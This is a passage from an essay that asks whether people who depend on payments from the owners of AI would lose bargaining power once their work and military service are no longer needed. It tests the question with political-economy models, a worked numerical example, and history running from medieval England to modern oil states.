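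Workers facing automation are in a similar position, except that their threat to strike may soon lose its force for good. If they called off a strike in return for a promise of lifelong payments, they would be accepting the kind of promise that fails in this model. They would do better to demand something that would still bind the owners after the threat is gone.

Most people who would depend on the owners of AI already have the vote. The model explains why elites grant it, but the threat of revolution that led them to do so would no longer exist. In the 2006 book, elites can also take democracy back by a coup, and they are tempted to when a coup would cost them less than the taxes voters impose. Machines that replaced soldiers could lower the cost of a coup, and an electorate that wanted the highest possible tax on AI would give elites more reason to attempt one.

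### When the vote stays but power moves

Elites may not need a coup. In a 2008 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson model formal and actual power separately. Groups gain actual power by spending on lobbying, bribery or armed supporters. Each member of a small elite gains a lot from favourable laws and has good reason to contribute. Each of several million citizens gains little and can hope that others will do the work. In simplified form, elites get the economic rules they want if

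elites' actual power > citizens' actual power + advantage from the vote + luck

Suppose the vote is worth 20 units on this scale. In the simplest version of the model, elites respond by buying 20 more units of influence, so they spend more but are as likely to get their way as they were before democracy. They stop at 20 because further influence is worth no more to them than it was before people had the vote. Democracy lowers their chance of getting their way when the advantage it gives citizens is too large for elites to offset profitably, or when something limits how much influence they can buy.

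AI could affect both sides of the inequality. Citizens' actual power would fall once they had no work to withhold, while owners with the trillion-dollar fortunes that Amodei expects could buy a lot of influence with a small part of their income. Owners might not bother to abolish elections, because changing a constitution takes time and effort, and they would have little reason to do it if they could already get the tax laws they wanted.

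Rights that workers won by making threats would therefore lose that protection, but they would not disappear at once. An elected legislature might cut the household's payment in one budget after another, long before anyone cancelled an election.

### A worked example

A simple rule combines much of this reasoning. Owners who care only about their own income will concede no more than it would cost them to refuse. They can refuse by putting up with a strike or revolt, or by paying to suppress it, and will choose whichever is cheaper. So

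largest concession = the smaller of the public's threat and the cost of repression

The public's threat is the loss from a strike plus the expected loss from a revolt, which is the chance of a revolt multiplied by the damage it would do. A one-in-five chance of losing 50, for example, is an expected loss of 10. The table applies the rule to invented figures.

| Situation | Output | Strike loss | Expected revolt loss | Cost of repression | Largest concession |
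|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 100 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| AI does the work | 100 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| AI also does the enforcement | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output grows, and so do the threat and the cost of repression | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Output and the threat grow, but repression stays cheap | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

At the start, the public could impose losses of 60 on the owners, but it can win concessions worth only 30 because suppressing it would cost the owners 30. Strike losses could therefore fall from 50 to 20 without reducing those concessions. Workers might lose more than half of their power to disrupt production while their pay and benefits stayed the same, so steady benefits during the early years of automation would not show that their leverage was intact.

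Once AI does the work, the public depends on the threat of revolt, and the limit falls to 10. Automating enforcement then lowers the limit to 1, because revolt becomes less likely to succeed and easier to put down. At this stage, the soldiers and police officers Borretti describes, who can refuse to act against a crowd, no longer matter.

The effect of growth depends almost entirely on whether the cost of repression rises with output. If it does, the owners might concede 100, as much as the whole economy produced before. People would have only 1% of the new output but would be far richer than when they worked. This is roughly the comfortable dependence that optimists describe. If repression still costs 1, the public might gain nothing from growth. Human police would probably expect their pay to rise as the economy grew, but machines built by other machines might get cheaper.

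The example leaves out elections. Suppose the owners could get round an unwelcome election result only by spending 20 on influence or a coup. They would then accept taxes of up to 20, even after AI had taken over both work and enforcement, whereas the table gives a limit of 1 for that case. A vote can therefore be worth a lot to people who have no other leverage, but its value depends on how much the owners would have to spend to get round it.

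### Recent models of revolt and of voters

Two preprints from 2026 bear on these numbers. Neither has the standing of the older models, which other researchers have examined for decades.

In *Crisis without Collapse*, an August 2026 preprint, the independent researcher Ova tries to explain why capitalism has survived at least fifteen predictions of its final crisis since 1848. Ova adopts Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which elites redistribute just enough to prevent a revolt and make their promises believable through the vote, constitutional rights and welfare systems that pay out automatically. As support, Ova cites a historical study finding that European countries extended the vote when revolution seemed more likely.

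Ova's main addition is a reason why threats fade. People judge their income against what they are used to, so a sudden fall makes revolt more attractive. But they gradually get used to the lower income. The period in which revolt is possible lasts

half-life of adaptation × log₂(fall in income ÷ smallest fall that could provoke a revolt)

The half-life is the time people take to get halfway used to a change. Ova uses values of 1.4 to 3.1 years, taken from research on happiness. If a fall were eight times as large as the smallest that could provoke a revolt, its effect would take three half-lives, or about four to nine years, to shrink to that minimum.

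Slow cuts might never provoke a revolt. Suppose people's expectations move 30% of the way towards their current income each year, which is within Ova's range. If the fund cut the household's monthly payment by $50 every year, the household would never get more than about $170 a month less than it expected. After 40 years it would be living on $2,000 a month instead of $4,000. If the payment were halved all at once, the household would get $2,000 a month less than it expected.

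These figures are only illustrations. Ova acknowledges that using happiness research to predict revolts is a large assumption, and has not counted the times when incomes fell sharply and no revolt followed.

Two other parts of the model would reduce the expected loss from a revolt. People are less willing to join one if they have more to lose, which is how Ova explains the calming effect of mortgages and pensions. A family whose whole income is a payment the government could stop would have a great deal to lose. A revolt also requires people to know that others will join. Ova argues that personalised news feeds make this harder, because nobody knows what everyone else has seen, but concedes that the evidence is mixed. In Russia, for instance, the spread of social media increased protest.

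Models in which elites concede exactly enough to prevent revolt wrongly predict that revolts never happen. Ova acknowledges this and suggests that real elites are unsure how much the public will tolerate. That uncertainty could help the public, since cautious owners might concede somewhat more than they need to. AI surveillance that showed owners how angry people were would let them keep concessions closer to the minimum.

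The other preprint, *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026), models citizens who use knowledge from their jobs when they vote. A customs specialist at a port may be well placed to judge a new inspection rule, but judging a plan to expand the port also requires knowing how inspections, ships and inland transport fit together. In the model, candidates put more effort into good policies when voters can tell them from bad ones, so the way companies organise work affects how well a country is governed. Employers have no reason to consider this effect, because they pay for knowledge only when it helps production.

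In this model, voters understand complicated policies better if AI takes over the narrow work of specialists, because more people then move into jobs that require a broad view. If AI takes over coordination instead, more people end up in narrow jobs and voters understand these policies less well. Bonomi shows that firms may automate coordination for a small gain in productivity even when society would be better off if they automated specialist work. When policies divide money between groups, candidates direct more of it to groups that understand policy better, because those groups respond more to what candidates offer.

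The evidence linking jobs to political knowledge is modest. In a Dutch survey, workers answered questions about family policy more accurately when their occupational knowledge matched the subject. In a European Central Bank survey, people with supervisory or strategic responsibilities knew more about inflation. Bonomi says neither result shows that the job caused the knowledge.

The citizens in Bonomi's model all have jobs, so it does not cover an economy in which AI does nearly everything. But if its central idea is right, losing work could weaken people's votes as well as their power to strike. People can notice that a payment has halved without professional knowledge, but they might need it to judge a minister's claim that the fund could afford no more. People without jobs would have more time to learn about such things, and AI could help them, though they would then depend on it for advice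 about its owners.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat the elite as a single actor, but owners compete with one another. In Olson's account of how democracy begins, rival leaders' best option is to share power when none can defeat the others and their followers are too mixed together for them to divide the territory. He thinks this happened in England in 1689, when the victorious groups accepted a parliament that included them all. Rival AI companies and governments might check one another in the same way.

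But an agreement among owners would protect owners first. Olson suggests that other groups in England later won the vote because existing voters profited from dealing with them and would have found them hard to suppress. Automation could remove both reasons for extending the vote.

These models rarely discuss courts except as something a dictator can ignore. Olson argues that secure property and lasting democracy need the same independent courts. Owners with valuable contracts would want such courts for their own disputes, and a judge who can enforce a contract for computing power can also enforce a right to a monthly payment, provided the law contains that right. Alaska's Supreme Court was free to rule against the governor but found nothing in the constitution that protected the dividend.

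The models also leave out norms, or shared ideas about what people owe one another. Norms may help explain a comparison that Ova uses to show how widely redistribution can vary. The Gini index runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. In 2019, the index for income after taxes and transfers was 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. If redistribution depended only on the threat of revolt, Finns would have to pose a much greater threat than Americans, and Ova offers no evidence that they do. Voting systems, trade unions and a stronger belief in equality seem more likely explanations, and some of these might survive the loss of work for a long time.

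The owners in these models also care about no one but themselves. This assumption may not distort the results much in a poor economy, where generosity is expensive, but in a very rich one generosity could matter more than leverage. If owners gave away 1% of an output of 10,000 out of kindness, they would give 100, which is 100 times what the public could force from them in the last row of the table.

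## What history shows about people who were needed and people who were not

The argument about AI depends on how much powerful people's treatment of others has come from need rather than kindness. If the argument is right, people should have gained income and rights when rulers and employers needed them more, and lost some of both when that need fell. Past cases can test only parts of the argument, and the changes in each case had several causes.

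### England after the Black Death

The plague reached England in 1348 and killed about half the population by the end of 1349. *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death* (Bailey, 2024) estimates that further outbreaks helped to reduce the population from about 5.5 million in the mid-1340s to 2.5 million in the mid-1370s. The survivors had the same skills and legal rights as before, but employers suddenly had to compete for their labour.

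The government tried to stop workers from profiting. The Ordinance of Labourers of 1349 and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 fixed wages at their level before the plague, required able-bodied people without jobs to accept work, and restricted people from leaving home for better pay. At first the royal justices enforced these laws vigorously. On one visit to Colchester in 1352 they collected more than £84 in fines, or about 6,750 days' pay for a carpenter at the old rate.

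The laws soon failed, and a carpenter's daily pay rose from 3 pence in the early 1340s to 4.3 pence in the early 1370s. The crown had very few officials, so it relied on unpaid local jurors and constables to report offenders, and Bailey finds that most did not bother. He searched the court records of eight manors, chosen because their lords had both the power and the motive to prosecute, and found no public prosecutions under the statute in seven of them. Scarce workers therefore benefited both because employers needed their labour and because the state needed their neighbours' help to control them.

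After the plague, some workers gained much later than others. Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs (2024), in *(In-kind) Wages and labour relations in the Middle Ages*, studied manorial accounts from 1270 to 1440. Day labourers' pay almost doubled between 1349 and 1350, but farm workers on yearly contracts saw no lasting rise until the 1370s. Their real pay then roughly doubled over sixty years.

One reason for the delay was that lords paid workers mainly in grain, which protected them when food prices jumped, but only while they stayed with the same lord. After the 1370s grain became cheaper and its price steadier, so this protection was worth less, and more workers left or threatened to leave. Claridge and colleagues also blame collusion between employers, which the labour laws made easier. Their findings suggest that people may hesitate to use the leverage they have when one provider guarantees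 their food.

Historians still disagree about how much workers gained. John Hatcher has argued that the traditional picture of a golden age relies too heavily on day wages, which were unrepresentative. Some economists think wages rose because there was more land for each worker, without any change in bargaining power. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the delay of more than twenty years before wages rose.

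### The same shortage in eastern Europe

In much of eastern Europe, labour shortages coincided with harsher serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's land and obliged them to work for him. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) explains why a shortage of labour could make lords want to take away workers' freedom. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, the Russian state paid many of its soldiers with land and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But Russia was also conquering new territory, and peasants left to settle there. The government gradually restricted peasants' right to move, and by the mid-seventeenth century they were serfs.

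Domar argues that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist together. If peasants can easily start their own farms, a landowner has to pay them as much as they would earn there, which leaves him nothing to live on. He can profit only if land runs short or the peasants lose the right to leave.

This theory suggests that serfdom should have returned to England after the plague, when land was plentiful and the landowning class was powerful. Domar admits that it does not explain why this did not happen. He suggests that the landowners were divided, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted other lords' peasants to be free to move. In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner objected more broadly that population had fallen in both eastern and western Europe, so the fall could not by itself explain why they diverged. He put more weight on the balance of power between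 lords and peasants, including how well villages could organise.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) combines these ideas in a model. Labor scarcity makes each worker's output more valuable, which gives employers more reason to use force. It may also improve workers' *outside option* (what they could get by leaving), which makes force less worthwhile. Coercion increases if the first effect is larger. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

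| Situation | Value of a worker's output | Outside option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| After it, near growing towns | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| After it, with few towns | 130 | 65 | 65 |

The incentive to coerce workers halves near the towns and rises by more than half elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think something like this happened in Europe. The east had fewer and weaker towns for serfs to escape to, while western demand raised the price of its grain. They offer this as a plausible reading of the history but do not test it.

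Two later studies provide some evidence that lords coerced serfs more where labour was scarce. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, examined 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found more coercion where there was more land per worker. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, used thousands of records of the work Estonian serfs owed their lords to study the effects of the plague of 1710–12, which cut Estonia's population from about 400,000 to 170,000. The death rate varied greatly from place to place, apparently for reasons unrelated to earlier local conditions, which makes it easier to separate the effect of scarcity from other causes. Lords demanded more work where labour had become scarcer, especially where serfs had few alternatives.

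Estonia's German-speaking landowners controlled access to towns and helped one another recover runaway serfs. The serfs revolted several times and lost. When the landowners abolished serfdom in 1816 and 1819, they kept the land, evicted many peasants and went on demanding labour from others. The last of these labour dues remained legal until 1856. Formal freedom did little for the peasants while they had nowhere else to make a living.

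### Indispensable people who had no say

Slavery is an even harder case for the view that being needed protects people. In 1860 the American South held almost four million people in slavery, and the cotton they grew made up more than half of the country's exports. Yet owners could sell these workers' children. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe slavery and forced labour as the most common forms of labour in most ancient civilisations. In their model, a more productive employer uses more force, so workers can suffer because their work is valuable. They also cite evidence that forced labourers often receive an income close to that of similar free workers, so a decent income does not prove that workers are treated well.

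Slavery rules out the simple claim that rulers look after the people they need. It is weaker evidence against the claim about economic leverage, because slaves could not withhold their work without risking a whipping or death. During the American Civil War, the arrival of Union troops gave enslaved people somewhere to run to, and hundreds of thousands left the plantations. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), W. E. B. Du Bois called this a general strike. About 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army. Historians still argue over how much credit for emancipation belongs to the slaves themselves and how much to the army and Lincoln, but the slaves' work became a source of leverage once they could withhold it.

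The period after slavery is just as hard to reconcile with the argument that being needed gives people power. Southern landowners still needed Black workers to grow cotton, but Southern states took away those workers' right to vote. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904, after a new state constitution imposed literacy and property tests. Violence and debt made it dangerous to organise and hard to leave. Being needed therefore did not protect their vote, or the freedom to organise and leave that gives workers leverage.

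The household with the halved payment would be in almost the opposite position. Its members could move, organise and vote, but nobody would need their work. Slavery shows that such rights matter a great deal, but not whether they would be enough on their own.

They would probably have little reason to fear forced labour, though. Domar compares what an owner gains and loses by replacing a slave with a free worker. The owner frees the slave only if

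extra output from a free worker > free worker's wage − cost of keeping a slave

Suppose a free worker produces 20 more than a slave. If the free worker's wage is 50 and a slave costs 20 to keep, freeing the slave costs the owner an extra 30, which is more than the 20 he would gain, so he refuses. If workers become so plentiful that the wage falls to 25, freeing the slave costs him only an extra 5, and he comes out ahead. Domar concludes that owning people becomes pointless in a crowded, poor society, and that they gain their freedom as long as they stay poor. People whose work had lost its value would be more likely to suffer neglect.

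### Soldiers, rioters and the vote

Rulers have needed ordinary people as soldiers as well as workers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways made it possible to move and supply enormous armies in the nineteenth century, and precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. The need for soldiers rose and fell with technology, and the argument about AI is that the need for workers will fall in a similar way.

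It is less certain whether soldiers' service won them rights. A 1918 law expanded Britain's electorate from about 8 million to 21 million and let men who had served in the war vote at 19 instead of 21. But it excluded women under 30, many of whom had made the army's shells. Prussia conscripted men throughout the nineteenth century, but until 1918 it weighted votes for its own parliament by how much tax each man paid.

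People have also kept their rights after governments stopped needing them as soldiers. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed to conscript. This is some of the best evidence that established rights can survive a loss of leverage. However, both governments still needed those men's work and taxes, so the men lost only part of their leverage.

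The threat of revolt has stronger statistical support as a cause of wider voting rights. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), the study Ova cites for this link, Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen examined European countries from 1820 to 1938. They measured the threat by revolutionary events in other countries, because reform can prevent unrest, which makes a country's own unrest a poor measure of the threat its rulers felt. Governments were more likely to widen the vote after revolutions abroad, as they would be if elites feared the same at home.

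Aidt and Raphaël Franck looked more closely at one reform, the Great Reform Act of 1832, in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, English farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed the threshing machines that were replacing them in winter work. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. In the 1831 election, constituencies with more riots nearby elected more politicians who favoured reform.

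The rioters, who were losing their work to machines, frightened the voters into making a concession but gained little from it themselves. The Act gave the vote mainly to better-off householders, and the authorities hanged 19 rioters and sent nearly 500 to Australia.

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico doubt that fear is the whole explanation. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), they argue that many members of the elite wanted a wider vote because it would change what politicians offered. Suppose a politician has £1,000 to spend. If there are 100 voters, he can give each £10, which they will prefer to a sewer worth £2 to each of them. If there are 10,000, he can give each only 10 pence, so promising the sewer wins more support. Wealthy people who received few favours and feared cholera could therefore gain from sharing the vote. As evidence, Lizzeri and Persico cite the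 growth in British towns' spending on public works and health.

Both explanations may be right, since fear could have persuaded some politicians and self-interest others. If Lizzeri and Persico are right, elites sometimes have reasons to keep a broad electorate even when it poses no threat to them. But those reasons depended on rich and poor sharing a water supply and catching the same diseases from it. Owners of AI who could buy clean water, medical care and security for themselves would have less reason to support politicians who promised these things to everyone.

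### The Scottish Highlands

The Highlands are a rare case in which we can follow the same landlords as their need for people rose and fell. Until the mid-eighteenth century, clan chiefs valued tenants partly as fighting men. The British government broke the chiefs' military power after the failed Jacobite rising of 1745–46, but landlords soon needed a large population for another reason. The coastal estates made kelp, a seaweed ash used in soap and glass, and gathering and burning the seaweed took a lot of labour. When their tenants began to leave for North America, landlords lobbied for the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803. Its stated purpose was to make ships safer, but it also made the crossing more expensive.

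Kelp prices collapsed after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, and Highland landlords who had tried to keep their tenants increasingly wanted them gone. The Sutherland estate had already begun moving thousands of people from the inland glens to the coast to make room for large sheep farms, which needed few workers. By the middle of the century, some landlords were paying for tenants to emigrate, and a few forced them onto the ships.

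Historians disagree about how much blame the landlords deserve. John Prebble's popular 1963 history treated the Clearances as the chiefs' betrayal of their own clans. Eric Richards and T. M. Devine give more weight to population growth, poor soil and landlords' debts, and Devine stresses that lowland Scotland also lost many of its small tenants, with less protest. Still, the landlords' reversal over emigration is hard to explain without their changing need for labour.

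The crofters, or small tenants, later won a good deal of protection without becoming more useful to their landlords. In the 1880s tenants on Skye refused to pay rent and fought the police who came to evict them. Newspapers took up their cause, and a royal commission heard their complaints. The Third Reform Act of 1884 gave many of them the vote, and in 1885 they helped elect several MPs who campaigned on their behalf. The Crofters Act of 1886 gave them secure tenure and a public body that could reduce their rents.

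The tenants' success weakens the claim that people with little economic leverage can obtain only charity. They combined rent strikes, public sympathy and votes to win an enforceable entitlement. But the law came too late for the families who had already left, and the landlords did not control the government that passed it.

### Ireland's soup kitchens

Potato blight reached Ireland in 1845 and destroyed almost the whole crop the next year. The government in London first employed hungry people on public works, then decided to feed them directly. According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, about three million people were living on public rations by the summer of 1847. That was more than a third of the population. Parliament had allocated £2.25 million, or 15 shillings for each person fed at the peak.

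The government then decided to start closing the kitchens in August, although the law allowed them to stay open until 30 September, as The Irish Times' *Harvest is small yet soup kitchens close* records. That year's potatoes were healthy, but farmers had planted only about a sixth of the usual area. Relief passed to the Poor Law, which drew on local Irish taxes. The Irish Times' *Soup kitchens seen as key to survival* notes that ministers had planned this change since February, although Poor Law districts in the south and west were already in financial trouble. About a million people died in the famine, many of them after the kitchens closed.

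Landlords had little reason to object. They owed the local tax on their smallest tenants' holdings, so each destitute family added to their costs, and many expected to earn more from cattle than from potato plots. Another rule denied relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre, which pushed hungry families to give up their land. Very few poor people in Ireland could vote.

Need does not explain everything here either. The historian Peter Gray stresses ideology, since influential ministers and officials thought that free food would make the Irish dependent and that the famine was a chance to reform their society. Britain also had a banking crisis in 1847. Still, Parliament found £2.25 million for the soup kitchens, but in 1833 it had found £20 million to compensate slave owners, so it could raise large sums for people with influence. The soup kitchens are also evidence of goodwill,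 because for several months the government fed three million people who could not have forced it to start and had no means of making it continue.

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argues that people can starve even when food is available. Whether they do depends on their *entitlement*, meaning the food they can lawfully obtain by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it from others. He estimates that Bengal had only about 5% less food in 1943 than its average over the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending drove up the price of rice much faster than farm labourers' wages, and two to three million people died. Some researchers think the harvest was worse than Sen's figures suggest. His general point applies to the household with the halved payment, which depends on transfers for all its food. If the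 transfers stopped, the household could go hungry even if the country had plenty of food.

Sen also claims that no working democracy with a free press has had a major famine. Governments that face elections and critical newspapers have strong reasons to act early, and preventing a famine is usually cheap. Critics cite hunger deaths in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, when both countries had elected governments, though people dispute how many died and how democratic the two countries were. Sen accepts that democracies are much worse at ending ordinary malnutrition than at preventing famine, as in India, where malnutrition gets less attention than a famine would.

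Sen's explanation of why democracies prevent famines is encouraging for people without economic leverage. Famines usually threaten less than a tenth of a population, so the victims' votes seldom decide an election, and victims rely on other voters reading about them and caring. A public living on AI transfers would be a majority and should be harder to ignore. But Sen's claim concerns mass starvation, which is visible and shocking, so it gives less reason to expect voters to prevent a slow decline in the value of those transfers.

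### Pullman, Illinois

In the early 1880s the railway-carriage maker George Pullman built a town for his workers south of Chicago. It had brick houses, running water, parks and a library, and his company owned all of it. The economist Richard Ely visited and described the town in *Pullman: A Social Study* (1885). He admired the houses, but found that residents could not buy their homes, that the company could end a lease at ten days' notice, and that people were afraid to criticise it. He called this a well-meaning kind of feudalism. Ely objected to the company's power to harm residents, even though it had harmed hardly anyone at that point.

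That power became important in the depression that began in 1893. The company dismissed many workers and cut the wages of the rest, but did not reduce rents. The United States Strike Commission, appointed by President Cleveland, found that the wage cuts averaged about 25%. After a cut of that size, a worker who earned $50 a month and paid $15 in rent would have had $22.50 left instead of $35, a fall of 36%. The commission found that rents were already 20% to 25% higher than for similar homes nearby. It also found that the company increased its dividends from $2.52 million to $2.88 million in the year to July 1894, while its wage bill fell from $7.2 million to $4.5 million.

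Pullman replied that the company was taking orders at a loss to keep people employed, and that its houses earned less than the 6% he had planned. The company let tenants fall behind on rent during the winter without evicting them. It made some concessions, but it decided what they would be. When a committee of workers asked for the old wages or lower rents in May 1894, the company refused both and soon afterwards dismissed three of the committee's members.

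The Pullman workers went on strike. They had little leverage of their own because so many people were looking for jobs, but the American Railway Union refused to handle trains with Pullman carriages. The boycott spread to perhaps 250,000 railway workers, who could stop much of the country's traffic. The federal government obtained a court order against the union's leaders and sent in troops, and the strike collapsed in July. The company made returning workers promise not to join the union.

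Pullman's residents could vote and were free to move to Chicago. Neither right helped them much that winter, because there was little work elsewhere and they could not vote out the company's directors. Their best chance was support from other workers whose labor was still needed. People living on payments from AI owners might have no such allies once the railways, ports and power stations ran without staff.

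A lawsuit eventually weakened the company's hold over its workers, which the strike had failed to do. Illinois sued the company for exceeding the powers in its charter, and in 1898 the state's Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the houses and other property that it did not need for making carriages. After the sale, the company could still cut its workers' wages, but it would no longer be their landlord.

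## What oil states show about governments that do not need their people's taxes

Governments funded by oil are a closer parallel to the AI scenario than company towns are. They can pay for schools, soldiers and palaces while taxing their citizens lightly or not at all, and they need few workers to produce the oil. Several countries have been in this position for half a century, so researchers can compare their outcomes.

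### Two opposite predictions

The theory of the rentier state goes back to Hossein Mahdavy, who in 1970 used the term for states, such as Iran, that receive substantial rents from foreigners. A *rent* is income beyond what it costs to keep production going. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, the rent is $60. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition to states where foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help to generate it, while most people just distribute or spend it.

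*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) collects the reasons why such states might escape accountability. People who pay little tax may see less reason to demand a say in government. Governments can use oil money to win supporters with jobs and favours, and to pay for police and soldiers. Growth from oil may also fail to bring the social changes that usually help democracy develop.

Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar relied on merchants for money and had to listen to them. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) describes how the merchants lost this economic leverage when oil income meant the rulers no longer needed their money. The merchants largely gave up their role in politics and received a generous share of the new wealth in return.

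Not everyone accepts the link between taxes and representation. John Waterbury, whom Ross cites, found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that the government account for its spending. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the revolts had not turned into pressure for democracy.

Scholars also disagree about how rulers with oil treat their people. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, set out two opposite predictions. Rentier state theory predicts that rulers will provide generous public services to keep people from protesting. Formal models predict that rulers will neglect people they do not need, because schools and clinics add little to the ruler's income, and educated citizens may be better at organising against him. Both predict that people will have little say, but they differ on whether people will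 be comfortable or poor. The same uncertainty applies to the household with the halved payment.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross tested the claim about democracy with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and checked whether its reliance on oil exports predicted its score five years later. He controlled for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD. In his model, oil exports equal to about 45% of national income, the level of Kuwait or Nigeria in the 1990s, lower a country's score by about 1.5 points.

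The loss was much smaller in richer countries. In Ross's example, a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year would lose 0.93 points if its income per head had been $800, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. Exports of metals and other minerals were also associated with less democracy, but exports of food and other farm products were not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many more people and its income goes mainly to private producers.

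Such a comparison can mislead if oil countries differ from others in some way the researcher has not measured. The states of the Arabian Peninsula, for instance, might be undemocratic because of their history. Researchers can guard against this by comparing each country only with itself at other times, a method known as *fixed effects*. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

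Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this problem their main criticism. They used data going back to 1800 to study changes within countries. They found that democracy tended to fall as resource income rose in only eight of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. The two rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a larger analysis of 163 countries, more oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

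In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did as late as 1949. Foreign companies also kept most of the rents until governments in the developing world renegotiated their contracts or seized the oilfields. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

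They found that from 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7% a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.7% a year for countries without oil and 1.6% for countries with it. If these later rates held for 20 years, a country without oil would have about a 53% chance of becoming democratic, and a country with oil about a 27% chance.

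Andersen and Ross also object to how Haber and Menaldo studied their 53 countries. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more over the same years. Looking only at the oil states can therefore make oil seem harmless even if it slowed their move toward democracy.

Their reply cannot prove that government control of oil income caused the change around 1980, because they lack reliable dates for when each government gained that control. The estimated effect also depends on which year they choose for the break. A large rise in oil income ($2,618 per person) lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the break is in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984. Even after 1984, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy within the producing countries. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does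 Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, use several time-series methods and find no robust long-run effect on democracy, civil liberties or political rights.

Oil income has probably helped some dictatorships survive since the 1970s, but it only weakly predicts how democratic any particular country will be. Andersen and Ross note that several studies find oil income keeps dictatorships in place but does not, on average, undermine democracies. The argument about AI is more alarming because it implies that established democracies will also become less accountable.

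### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Eibl and Hertog ask why some rulers share oil wealth and others keep it. They begin with two countries that each received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor around 1970, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades.

In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89. President Teodoro Obiang's small circle controlled the oil money, and most of the population remained in severe poverty.

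The comparison is somewhat unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which began earning large sums from oil only in the 1990s, while Oman had been exporting it since 1967. But after about 15 years of oil money, Equatorial Guinea's government had the means to save more children and should have done so, and its income did not fall when it failed to.

Oman was once as neglectful. Sultan Said bin Taimur, who ruled when oil production began, hated debt and stalled most plans for schools and clinics. His 1968 budget gave 75% of spending to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." The rulers in the formal models reason in much the same way.

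A rebellion began in 1965 in Dhofar, a region in southern Oman. By 1968 its leaders were Marxists who wanted to overthrow the national government. Their supporters complained mainly that Oman stayed poor while its oil income grew. A second group began to organise in the north in 1969. British diplomats and members of the Omani elite feared that the sultan would lose power, and in July 1970 his son Qaboos deposed him with British support.

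Qaboos ordered new schools, clinics and water supplies within days. Government spending more than doubled by 1971 but was still only 92% of revenue. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. He also spent heavily on the army, which defeated the rebels by 1976. Oil let him pay for both welfare and repression, while a poorer ruler might have had to choose between them.

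British records show that Qaboos saw development as a way to keep the country stable, but also that he had complained in private about his father's neglect as early as 1966, so he may have wanted to help people anyway. The threat worked because it led others to replace Said, who had faced the rebellion for five years and barely changed course. If the only owner who mattered had been as stubborn as Said and impossible to remove, the same threat might have achieved nothing.

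### Which threats brought welfare

To see whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog studied countries around the world from 1950 onwards. They identified organised mass movements that seriously threatened a government, and separated those that wanted to take over the state from those that wanted to break away from it. For each threatened country, they estimated what would have happened without the threat, based on other countries that had followed similar trends beforehand. They then compared that estimate with what actually happened over the next 15 years.

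The clearest results concern secondary schools. The table gives the estimated change in the share of children enrolled, in percentage points.

| Aim of the movement | Oil-rich countries | Oil-poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| To take over the government | +15.0 | −0.5 |
| To break away from the country | +0.4 | −5.5 |

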